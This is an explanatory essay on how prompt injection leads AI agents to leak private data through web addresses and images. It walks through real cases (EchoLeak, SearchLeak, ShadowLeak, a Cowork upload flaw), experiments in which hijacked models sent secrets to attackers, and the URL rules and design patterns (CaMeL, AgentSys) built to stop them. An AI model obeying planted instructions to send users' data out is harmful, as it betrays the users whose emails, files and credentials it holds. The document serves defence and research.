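Out-of-band XXE attacks put data in an address too, so they work even against applications that never display what they parse. According to PortSwigger's *Finding and exploiting blind XXE vulnerabilities*, the attacker hosts a DTD on their own server and submits a document that refers to it. The DTD makes the parser read a private file and then request an address that contains the file's text. Acunetix, which makes website security scanners, notes that this version of XXE depends on the extra request to the attacker's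 server.

A parser that refuses all external entities and DTDs never downloads the attacker's declarations, so it never sends the second request.

An agent leaks data through the same sort of request, but the data gets into the address differently. A parser copies the contents of a particular file, so the attacker has to know or guess the file's name. With an agent, the planted instruction can describe the information in ordinary words and leave the model to find it. Lan and colleagues compare this attack with server-side request forgery and consider it more powerful, because the attacker doesn't need to know how the agent's tools work. But it is less reliable, since a model may ignore the instruction.

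### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which is about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. David C adapted the term for language models.

In a system folder, Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could choose a file for the compiler to write debugging notes to. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in that folder, which held the company's billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging notes. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

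The customer had no right to change the billing file. The compiler had no bug in the usual sense, because its code had been correct until Tymshare added the extra permission. According to Hardy, the compiler was using permissions from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using for a particular file.

Hardy considered having the compiler refuse the billing file by name, but the folder held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever the company added another. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

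In an XXE attack, the parser is the confused deputy, because it uses the server's access to open a file that the document names. In a URL leak, the agent is the deputy, and it uses the user's request tool to send the user's private data to an address in the planted text. In older cases, the usual question is whose authority the deputy is using. Lan and colleagues see one difference, which is that an agent can also be wrong about what its user wants. It may treat a planted request as a necessary step in the job the user gave it.

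Hardy's point about the added permission applies to agents too. A tool for reading web pages can be fairly safe in an agent with no access to private data, but become dangerous when a developer later adds a tool for the user's mailbox, even if neither tool changes.

### Willison's three conditions

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. The table applies these three conditions to an agent comparing chairs and shows how a ban on all outside fetches affects each one.

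| Condition | In the chair example | After a ban on all outside fetches |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent can read the buyer's email and budget | No change |
| Untrusted content | The supplier wrote the product page | Less of it, but uploaded files and emails can still contain planted text |
| Outside communication | The agent can open pages, and the chat program loads images | No page, image or preview requests, but the buyer can still click a link, and other tools may send messages |

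A fetch ban is therefore mainly a way to remove outside communication. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running collection of cases, describes this as generally the easiest of the three to remove. An assistant that can't read the user's mail is little use for managing it, and untrusted text is also hard to keep out. After the security company Zenity Labs showed that a support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor leak a secret, Cursor's makers advised users to connect it only to systems with trusted content. Willison thought this would be difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

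Willison lists fourteen reports of such leaks in AI products between April 2023 and February 2025, from ChatGPT and Google Bard to Slack and Grok, and three more in the spring of 2025. The companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route that carried the data out. These fixes don't help people who combine tools from different suppliers, because each supplier controls only its own part.

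A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's server that connects agents to its code-hosting site let an agent read public problem reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and propose changes in public. Stolen data could leave in a proposal on GitHub itself, so a rule against opening unfamiliar websites would not have stopped it.

The three conditions apply only to data theft, not to other harms such as the false price claim. Even when all three are present, the theft succeeds only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Willison wrote in June 2025 that attackers could "easily" get a model to do so, but this is less true of the best current models unless the attacker can keep revising the text.

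### Blocking the request after the hijack

Lan and colleagues measured both whether the model tried to send data and whether the request arrived, so their experiment is useful for judging a fetch ban. Their agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters. The model's context contained made-up secrets and the page the user wanted summarised, and the model had a tool for sending web requests. The simulated attacker's server recorded whatever arrived.

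They varied where the planted instruction appeared on the page, how the agent reached the page, and how the instruction asked for the data. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. At least one request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. Someone checking only the agent's answers would have missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the summaries looked harmless.

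A request leaks data only if it contains the secret. A request arrived in about 99% of the 240 runs that used the simplest form of instruction, and the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of them.

No requests reached the attacker's server in 120 control runs with harmless pages. This confirms that the planted text caused the requests in the other runs. The test was easy to pass, though, because a harmless page presumably contained neither the attacker's address nor any reason to contact it.

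Lan and colleagues then tried several defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Model attempted the request | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around the page's text | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allow-list | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% |
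| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All defences together | 0% | 0% |

The stricter system prompt told the model to treat web content as data and never follow instructions in it, but the model still sent the request in 20 of 30 runs. Delimiters, which mark where the outside text begins and ends, made no difference on their own. With both defenses, the model leaked data in 17 runs, but a difference of three could easily be due to chance in samples this small. For the stricter prompt alone, 20 of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 81%.

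With the allow-list, the model was still hijacked and attempted the request in all 30 runs, but the tool refused every time, which stopped the leak. The small sample matters much less here because the tool refused any destination that did not exactly match one of four permitted domains. A better-written instruction might get past the system prompt, but it could not add a domain to the list.

Microsoft calls a defence deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic if it only makes success less likely. It uses probabilistic methods to reduce hijacks and tries to design its products so that a successful hijack does no harm. Lan and colleagues' results support this approach, at least for requests to an address clearly off the list. They deliberately chose such an address and did not measure how many useful requests the list would also have blocked.

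The other filters provide weaker evidence. The "redirect detection" filter did not follow redirects, and the attack in this test didn't use one. It blocked IP addresses, certain domain endings and a short list of suspicious words, one of which appears in the experiment's own addresses. An attacker who chose an ordinary-looking address might have gotten past it.

The last two filters inspect an address after the model has written it, so they should not affect how often the model tries to send one. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with the word filter and to zero with the filter for random-looking values. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret, and that it avoided random-looking values when the filter was active. But a rewritten secret would have passed the word filter and reached the server, and they describe no way for the model to know that either filter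 was there. Something else about the test probably explains the lower rates.

The 88.1% also can't be used as an estimate for products in use. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured the attacker by placing the secrets directly in the context, using a minimal system prompt and spelling out how to call the tool. They tested only one model, which is far behind current ones. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better and use tools more reliably. Chen and colleagues' results for newer models don't support this for fixed attack text, which succeeded in at most 4% of cases. The allow-list result applies better to products in use because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

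### Images that carried data out of products

Chat programs had this problem before most of them could fetch web pages. In 2023, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported to OpenAI and Microsoft that planted text could make their chatbots write image addresses containing private data. According to his post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft added a Content Security Policy in response in May 2023 that generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images. OpenAI showed little interest at first, but by December it had made ChatGPT check whether an image was safe before displaying it. Willison (2023) welcomed the check but found it a bit odd, since OpenAI could simply have blocked images from other sites.

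The best-known case, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's files. Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An outsider sent an employee an email containing a planted instruction, which took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The instruction then led Copilot to put private data into the address of an image in its answer.

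Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* states that anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the whole chat history and the company files it had retrieved. Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, also titled *EchoLeak* (2025), explains that the employee's program requested the image as soon as the answer appeared. A Content Security Policy was supposed to block images from unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft preview service that would fetch an outside address on request. The employee's program contacted this service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

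Turning off web browsing would not have prevented any of this, because the instruction arrived by email and the data left when the program displayed the answer. A ban on outside images would have stopped the automatic leak, provided it also covered images relayed by Microsoft's own services.

In May 2025, before Aim Labs published the flaw, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from outside messages, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent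 Systems* (2026).

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a related flaw in the enterprise search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The instruction was in a link to Microsoft's own site rather than in a document, so the victim had to click once. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that the attack could expose emails, calendar entries and files the victim was allowed to open. Some of those emails might contain security codes for other accounts.

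An image request carried the data out here too. Copilot was supposed to turn any image code in its answer into harmless text, but it did so only after the answer was complete, and the browser requested the image while the text was still appearing. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites, and Bing's servers then requested the attacker's address to analyse the picture.

Microsoft's advisory of 4 June 2026, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, rates the flaw critical, with a score of 6.5. It reports no known attacks and states that Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw, but does not describe the change. Varonis recommends sanitizing answers as the program displays them, and checking lists of permitted sites for services that fetch any address a stranger gives them.

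Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that when someone reports a leak of this kind, it fixes the reported case and looks for variants. Yet SearchLeak later relied, as EchoLeak had, on an image address and a permitted service that passed the request on. In both cases, a deterministic rule covered the browser's request but not the one the service made next. Microsoft can correct this ordinary software error without making the model better at recognising planted instructions.

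Faulty lists of permitted sites have caused leaks in other products too. In a September 2025 case from Willison's collection, Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain that the company had let expire. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received customer contact data in its logs. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop its agent from producing links to untrusted sites. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also accepts form submissions, so an image request could submit the contents of sensitive emails to an attacker's form. Superhuman issued a fix in January 2026.

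Images in emails can also leak data. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval, presumably because a message to oneself seems harmless. But the message could contain an outside image, and the data left when the user opened the message. The agent had contacted nobody outside the company by then, so a monitor that watched only the agent's web requests would have missed the leak.

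In ShadowLeak, the model made the request with a tool instead of leaving it to the user's browser. The target was ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can browse the web and, with the user's permission, read a Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts that a planted email made the agent look for private information in the inbox and open a web address containing it, and that the attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's security software might have no record of it. Because the request never passes through the company's network, the company can't stop it by blocking suspicious sites there and has to rely on the restrictions the provider builds into the tool.

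## Rules on which addresses an agent may open

A provider could stop URL leaks through its page fetcher by removing the tool, much as a programmer stops XXE attacks by turning off external entities. Few programs needed external entities, but an agent that can't open pages can't check today's price, read a supplier's terms of sale or use any other information it hasn't been given.

Someone who asks an agent to compare three chairs wants it to open web pages, but seldom needs it to write a new address that contains details from the conversation. Refusing to open such addresses could prevent most URL leaks and leave most browsing intact. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken this approach, but they differ in how they decide which addresses to allow.

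### What each rule guarantees

A list of approved sites restricts only the server's name. If `chairs.example` is on the list, the model can still write anything after the name, including the buyer's email address, and the supplier will receive it. Other rules compare the whole web address with a set of permitted ones. The model can choose any address from the set but can't add anything to that address.

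| Rule | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Can the agent read the chair's terms of sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fetching | The page fetcher sends no requests | Planted text in uploaded files, and leaks through other tools | Only if the buyer uploads them |
| Approved sites | Every request starts at a site on the list | Private data in addresses on those sites, and redirects to other sites | Only if the supplier's site is on the list |
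| Addresses the user typed | The model can't write or alter an address | Addresses in text that the user pasted from elsewhere | Only if the buyer pastes the link |
| Addresses returned by search | The model can't write or alter an address | Planted text on any page the search engine lists | Yes, if a search finds the page |
| Addresses already public | The exact address existed independently of the conversation | Planted text on any public page | Yes, if the provider's records include the link |

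These guarantees cover only the agent's requests, so under every rule in the table, a hijacked agent can still tell the buyer that the chair is the cheapest. Small leaks also remain possible under any rule that permits some fetching, because a site's owner can see which permitted addresses the agent opens, as Johann Rehberger points out on Embrace The Red.

Developers can combine the rules. A purchasing department might approve three suppliers' sites and let its agent open only addresses on those sites that the buyer typed or a search returned. The agent then couldn't visit any other site or write the buyer's details into an address on an approved one.

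### Lists of approved sites

A list of approved sites is easy to understand but hard to write well. In an older version of its fetch tool's documentation, Anthropic says that an entry such as `chairs.example` also covers subdomains such as `docs.chairs.example`, and that a developer can limit an entry to part of a site. It also warns that letters from different alphabets can look identical, so two names that look the same may belong to different owners. Anthropic recommends using only ASCII characters, the basic unaccented Latin set, and checking the list regularly.

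OpenAI gives redirects as one reason for not relying on site lists. A server can answer a request with a second address instead of a page, and the fetcher normally requests that address too. If the check covers only the first address, it can approve a request that ends at an attacker's server. Developers can check every new address before following it or refuse redirects altogether, but many legitimate sites use redirects, so refusing them breaks some ordinary links.

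Data can also leak to a site that belongs on the list of allowed addresses. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's own service because the agent can't run without it. Someone outside the company reported that a planted instruction could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The network check allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

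Anthropic concluded that approving a site means approving everything an agent can do through it, including uploads to a stranger's account. The company fixed this with a proxy, a program between the agent and the network. The proxy accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the access token for the current Cowork session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. This is close to the remedy Hardy preferred for the confused deputy, because the proxy checks whose authority a request uses as well as where it is going.

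Chen and colleagues noted in *IPI-proxy* that an approved site can also contain planted instructions, since strangers can often post on it. Willison (2025) still considers a list of approved sites much stronger protection than the fetch tool's other rules, provided that nobody can use the listed sites to collect data. Willison called that condition tricky to meet, and Anthropic's own service did not meet it in the Cowork case.

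### OpenAI's check for public addresses

OpenAI also objected to site lists because people visit far more sites than any list can include. A strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless pages, and people who see many false alarms learn to click through them without thinking.

Some evidence for this comes from a related setting. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably fine, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users.

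OpenAI therefore chose a different test, which it described in January 2026. Instead of judging the site, its software checks whether the exact address is already public:

1. A crawler, a program that visits public pages much as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the software compares the whole address with the crawler's records.
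3. If the address matches, it loads without interrupting the user.
4. If it doesn't match, the software either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. It also displays the address, and the user can copy it or open it.

The check works because the crawler has no access to the conversation. Suppose a planted sentence leads the model to write a web address on the supplier's site that contains the buyer's email address. The crawler is very unlikely to have recorded that web address, so the request doesn't go out unless the buyer approves it. The web address of the supplier's terms of sale is the same for every visitor. If the crawler has recorded it, the page loads.

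Comparing the whole URL also stops many harmful redirects. An approved site could normally forward the buyer's email address to an attacker only if the first request contained it, and a URL with the email address added wouldn't match.

OpenAI applies the same check to pages the agent fetches and to images the user's browser loads when it displays the answer. A site list in the page fetcher would not cover those images.

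OpenAI describes a public address as "much less likely" to contain a user's private data, and it calls the check one layer among several. It also says that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. The chair supplier's page would pass because it is public. Most of the pages on which Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions would also pass if OpenAI's crawler has visited them, since the researchers took most of their cases from a public archive of crawled pages.

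A technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, accompanied OpenAI's post. According to Rehberger's summary on Embrace The Red, ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user typed it. This exception is sensible, since a user who pastes a private link usually wants the agent to open it.

According to Rehberger, the version of the check that OpenAI introduced in December 2023 gave no indication of how it judged an address. Rehberger found several ways around it, and OpenAI had not added it to the Mac and iPhone apps. A stronger version arrived around August 2025. Rehberger considers the present rule a significant improvement, but warns that not every developer at OpenAI may know about it and use it in new features. Similarly, a parser setting protects only the programs in which someone has turned it on.

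### Anthropic's rule on where an address came from

Anthropic's fetch tool checks whether an address has already appeared in the conversation, and where. Claude can't write a new address and open it. According to Anthropic, the tool accepts addresses from three sources:

- messages from the user;
- results from tools that the developer's own software runs;
- results from earlier web searches and page fetches.

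The tool refuses to open an address that appears only in Claude's own output. When Anthropic released the tool in September 2025, Willison tested the same restriction in the Claude app and found that Claude could not open addresses it had constructed. Even a fully hijacked model therefore cannot leak private data in the common way, by adding it to an attacker's address and opening the result.

Willison also saw a weakness in how the rule defines a user's message. Many applications put emails, documents or web pages into the same message as the user's request, so an outsider's address can count as one the user supplied. This is less serious than letting the model write its own addresses, because the tool still can't add anything to the outsider's address, but the tool may load a page the user never chose.

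The developer's own tools raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a Chinese version of the web fetch tool's documentation whose examples use Claude Opus 5.5, explains that these tools may repeat text that Claude wrote. For instance, a tool that runs code returns whatever the code prints, so an address that Claude composed can come back in the result and then count as permitted. Developers can exclude the results of such tools with the `url_sources` setting.

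The setting can accept results from all tools except those on a list, or only from those on a list. If a developer later adds another tool, the fetcher will automatically accept addresses from it under the "except" form but not under the "only" form. Hardy objected to protecting Tymshare's billing file by name for the same reason.

Anthropic also describes a check for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. If an address seems to contain one, the tool rejects the address unless the credential appears in the developer's instructions or in the text of a user's message. A credential that appears only in a tool's result doesn't qualify.

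Earlier page fetches were the source of addresses that caused the most trouble. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul, a researcher, had found a flaw in the Claude app's version of the rule. Claude's chat feature can access memories of the user's past conversations, and the fetch tool could open links in pages it had already fetched. Paul used such links to obtain a user's name, home city and employer.

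The owner of a page writes its links, so an outsider could add addresses to the set that the tool would accept, although Claude still could not write its own. The rule relied on the assumption that addresses from fetched pages were independent of the user's private data, which fails when an attacker chooses those addresses.

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and paid no reward for the report. It then stopped the tool from opening links that appeared only in fetched pages. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reported the change and said it had prevented the attack "for now".

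This rule is the closest equivalent in a widely used agent to turning off external entities. In both cases, a document can contain a reference, but that alone isn't enough for fixed code to follow it. The chair page's link to the terms of sale still enters Claude's context as text. Claude can read it, mention it in the answer or be misled by the words around it, but the tool won't open it.

The agent's rule is usefully looser than a parser's because it leaves other ways to get the missing text. A parser that refuses external entities has none, but the buyer can paste the link into the chat, or Claude can search for the supplier's terms and open the result. The address then comes from the user or the search engine, so the supplier alone no longer decides that the agent will visit the page.

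The change seems to apply only to Claude's own apps. In its developer documentation, Anthropic still lists earlier fetches among the default sources. A developer who wants the stricter rule can use `url_sources` to accept addresses from web searches but not from fetched pages. Many developers will probably keep the default, as they did for years with XML parsers.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

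OpenAI and Anthropic enforce these rules in code. A developer could instead write them into the model's instructions, which takes a few minutes and requires no change to the tool. In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested how well such instructions work in TicketOracle, an application they had built.

TicketOracle answers questions about concerts. Its model has a single tool, which requests whatever address the model supplies and returns the reply. The tool runs on the same machine as an administration service that holds user records and can delete them, so it can contact this service even though people outside can't do so directly. The attacks in the experiment were therefore server-side request forgery, not URL leaks. They still show what happens when a model has to enforce a rule about addresses.

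One version of the application had no restrictions. In the other, the prompt listed the permitted addresses and concerts and told the model to refuse everything else. Neither version had a check in the tool's code.

The researchers tried five attacks on seven models, with ten trials of each in one conversation. In four, someone typed a request into the chat. In the fifth, the attacker had planted an instruction in a concert review, and an ordinary user later asked about the concert. The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten. The first five result columns cover the version without restrictions.

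| Model | Detect a running service | Read user records | Change records | Change records, with an empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, with the list in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
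| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The list in the prompt stopped all four typed attacks on every model, including the three that had almost always complied. It also stopped the planted review on GPT-oss. But the list was text in the model's context, just like the review, and on Llama the review still succeeded in all ten trials.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that the list made Llama more vulnerable, since the review had succeeded only six times without it, but the experiment doesn't establish this. When they tested the restricted version, they also added text to the review to overcome the list, so the two tests differed in more than the list. The ten trials also shared a conversation, so one success could have made the next more likely. Even with ten independent trials for each version, a difference between six and ten successes could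 easily be due to chance.

The zeros are uncertain for the same reason, since no successes in ten independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of about a quarter. In most of the attacks, a trial counted as a success only if the model also repeated the result to the user, so a model that made the forbidden request without mentioning it would have scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 never made the request, but the table doesn't show whether the other models with zeros did.

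A rule in code does not depend on the model's judgement. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only the name of a concert. The application would check the name against its own list and build the address itself, so nothing in a review could change where the request goes. They also recommend blocking the agent's access to internal addresses at the network level and requiring a login for the administration service, even for requests from the same machine.

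They did not test these measures, but the experiment by Lan and colleagues supports them. In that experiment, domain allow-lists protected the agent considerably better than rules in the prompt did. Code can also contain mistakes, as the Cowork leak showed, but programmers can correct them.

How well a rule in a prompt works also depends heavily on its wording. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that a broadly worded confidentiality rule reduced leaks from 31.9% to zero, but the rate was 48.8% with a version that named specific behaviours and left out the general clause.

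Sometimes a model has no obvious reason to refuse a harmful instruction. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but told Claude to send login details to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for a conflict with the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have prevented the leak.

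Anthropic has some of the strongest results for model-level defences. On one of Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic still argues that these defences aren't enough on their own, because they change what a model tends to do without limiting what it is able to do.

### What the restrictions cost

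The benefit of these rules is easier to measure than their drawbacks. OpenAI gives no figure for how often its check blocks a page the user needed. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not report whether TicketOracle still answered ordinary questions well with the list in its prompt.

In Claude Code, restricting network access helped cut permission requests by 84%. Anthropic replaced many of the requests with a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. Within it, Claude can read files and change those in the project folder, but it has no network access unless someone allows it. Claude therefore no longer has to ask before doing things that the sandbox makes reasonably safe.

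This measures interruptions, not finished work, and some tasks may have failed because Claude could not open a page. Programming is also a favourable case because much of the material is already in the project folder, whereas an agent that compares products has to visit sites that nobody listed beforehand.

Each rule makes some ordinary pages harder to reach. OpenAI's crawler can't normally record pages behind a login, documents shared through a private link, or pages generated for one visitor, and it may not yet have reached a page published this morning. Users can still open all of these after a warning, but if they see the warning often, they may start to ignore it, which is the problem OpenAI wanted to avoid.

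Anthropic's change mainly affects tasks that span several linked pages, such as reading a manual with a page for each chapter. If a search doesn't return the next chapter, the user has to paste its address. The developer version of the tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters. That limits how much data one address can carry, but it also blocks ordinary pages on some shop and database sites that use longer addresses.

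Anthropic advises developers who are worried about leaks of sensitive data to consider turning off the fetch tool, capping the number of fetches or allowing only approved sites. A cap might be reasonable for a shopping agent, though a low one would end a long comparison before the agent had seen every product.

Requests are hardest to handle when the user wants the agent to send a private detail. If the buyer asks what delivery to Leeds would cost, the agent may have to write a web address that contains the town. Anthropic's tool would refuse that address unless it had already appeared in the conversation. OpenAI's software would treat it as unverified if the crawler had never recorded it, and might show the buyer a warning and ask for approval. Neither rule distinguishes a request prompted by the buyer's question from one prompted by a planted sentence. The buyer would have to do that by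 reading the warning and remembering whether they had asked about delivery.

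## Designs in which document text cannot choose the agent's actions

If the agent planned its steps before reading the supplier's page, the buyer would not have to work out whether a planted sentence had prompted a request. The plan would include a request about delivery to Leeds if the buyer had asked about it, and nothing on the page could add one.

Several recent designs build on this idea and aim to meet the fourth condition that made parser settings so effective, that the text left in a document does not act as instructions. They assume that planted text may mislead a model, and they use ordinary code to limit the consequences. In the strictest designs, the agent plans from the user's request alone. Outside text can fill in values, such as a price, but cannot select steps. Code also checks where a value came from before the agent uses it for something sensitive, such as a payment.

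### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that CaMeL extends the "dual LLM" pattern he proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named slots, which the privileged model can pass to tools without seeing their contents.

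Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address as Bob's, and the agent will then send the document there.

CaMeL closes the gap by keeping track of where each value came from:

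1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. When the program needs a fact from a document, the interpreter gives the document to the quarantined model with a question and the type of answer it will accept.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
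4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. A policy might always allow reading the latest email, but allow sending one only to a trusted address. If the address is not trusted, the system can ask the user.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives a general form of the check in the last step. The policy allows a call only if ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓ_i ⊑ π_i for every argument *i*, where ℓ is the tool's label at the time of the call, ℓ_i is the argument's label, each π is the policy's limit, and ⊑ means "within". Labels usually record both integrity (whether an outsider could have influenced the value) and confidentiality (who may read it). For a tool that sends data out, the policy can require that every recipient be allowed to read the data.

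### The chair page in CaMeL

Suppose the buyer gives the addresses of three chairs and asks for a comparison. A simplified program for one chair might look like this:

```
page = open_page("https://chairs.example/tilt")
price = ask_reader("What does this chair cost?", page, answer=number)
notes = ask_reader("Describe its main features.", page, answer=text)
show_user(price, notes)
```

The planning model writes all four lines before the agent opens the page. The supplier's sentence reaches only the quarantined model, which may follow it and write in `notes` that the chair is the cheapest. The buyer would then read a false claim, so the hijack would partly succeed. But the sentence can't make the agent open another address, search the buyer's email or place an order, because the interpreter runs only the calls in the program.

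The type of answer also matters. `price` must be a number, so it can't contain the word "cheapest". If ordinary code compares the three numbers, the sentence has no effect on the ranking. The page could still lead the quarantined model to report a wrong number, though the supplier could achieve much the same by publishing a false price.

If the buyer also wants the comparison emailed to a colleague, the policy allows it because the colleague's address comes from the buyer's request. If the program is meant to email the sales address on the supplier's page, that address carries the supplier's label, and the interpreter may ask the buyer before sending. A label on the buyer's budget could keep the budget out of that email.

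Displaying an answer can load images, so a developer has to either apply the policy to `show_user` too or remove outside images from the answer.

FIDES, a related system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is less strict about what the planning model may see. It hides a tool's result only if adding that result would make the context less trusted or more confidential. The planning model can therefore read other results directly and choose its steps one at a time.

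### Six patterns for narrower agents

Many agents do only one job and don't need their own interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs that share a principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
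|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Nothing to the model's choices, because no outside text returns to it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
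| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing outside text, and another reads it without tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that code then runs, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program works with |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message from the context once the model has chosen an action | Distort the answer through the retrieved results |

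The last pattern is for agents whose users may be hostile or may have pasted in an attacker's text. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply map-reduce to a product recommender, which is similar to the buyer's agent. A separate, isolated model would read each supplier's page and return a few restricted values, and another step would combine them. A sentence planted on one supplier's page could then affect what the agent records about that supplier's chair, but not how it reads the competitors' pages.

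These patterns deliberately limit the tasks an agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they ask which useful agents can. An action selector suits a customer service bot that only sends people to the right settings page, but it is useless for comparing chairs.

### AgentSys and ROPE

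CaMeL fixes its program before the agent has read anything, which makes it hard for the agent to respond to surprises. Two systems from 2026 let the agent keep planning as it works.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, start from the observation that planted text normally stays in the context and can influence every later decision. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 60.5% of the time if the text arrived with the first result, but only 15.4% if it arrived with the second. AgentSys keeps such text away from the main agent:

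1. The main agent chooses a tool and states in advance what it wants back, such as a price as a number and a warranty as text.
2. The tool's output goes to a temporary worker agent, which sees neither the user's request nor the main agent's history.
3. The worker fills in the requested fields. It may call further tools, but a validator, which is another model, has to approve any call that could change something outside. The validator sees the user's request and a list of earlier calls, but not the outside text. If it refuses, a third model removes text that looks like instructions, and the worker tries again, up to a limit.
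4. Code passes the answer to the main agent only if it is valid JSON, a common data format. The worker's other text is discarded.

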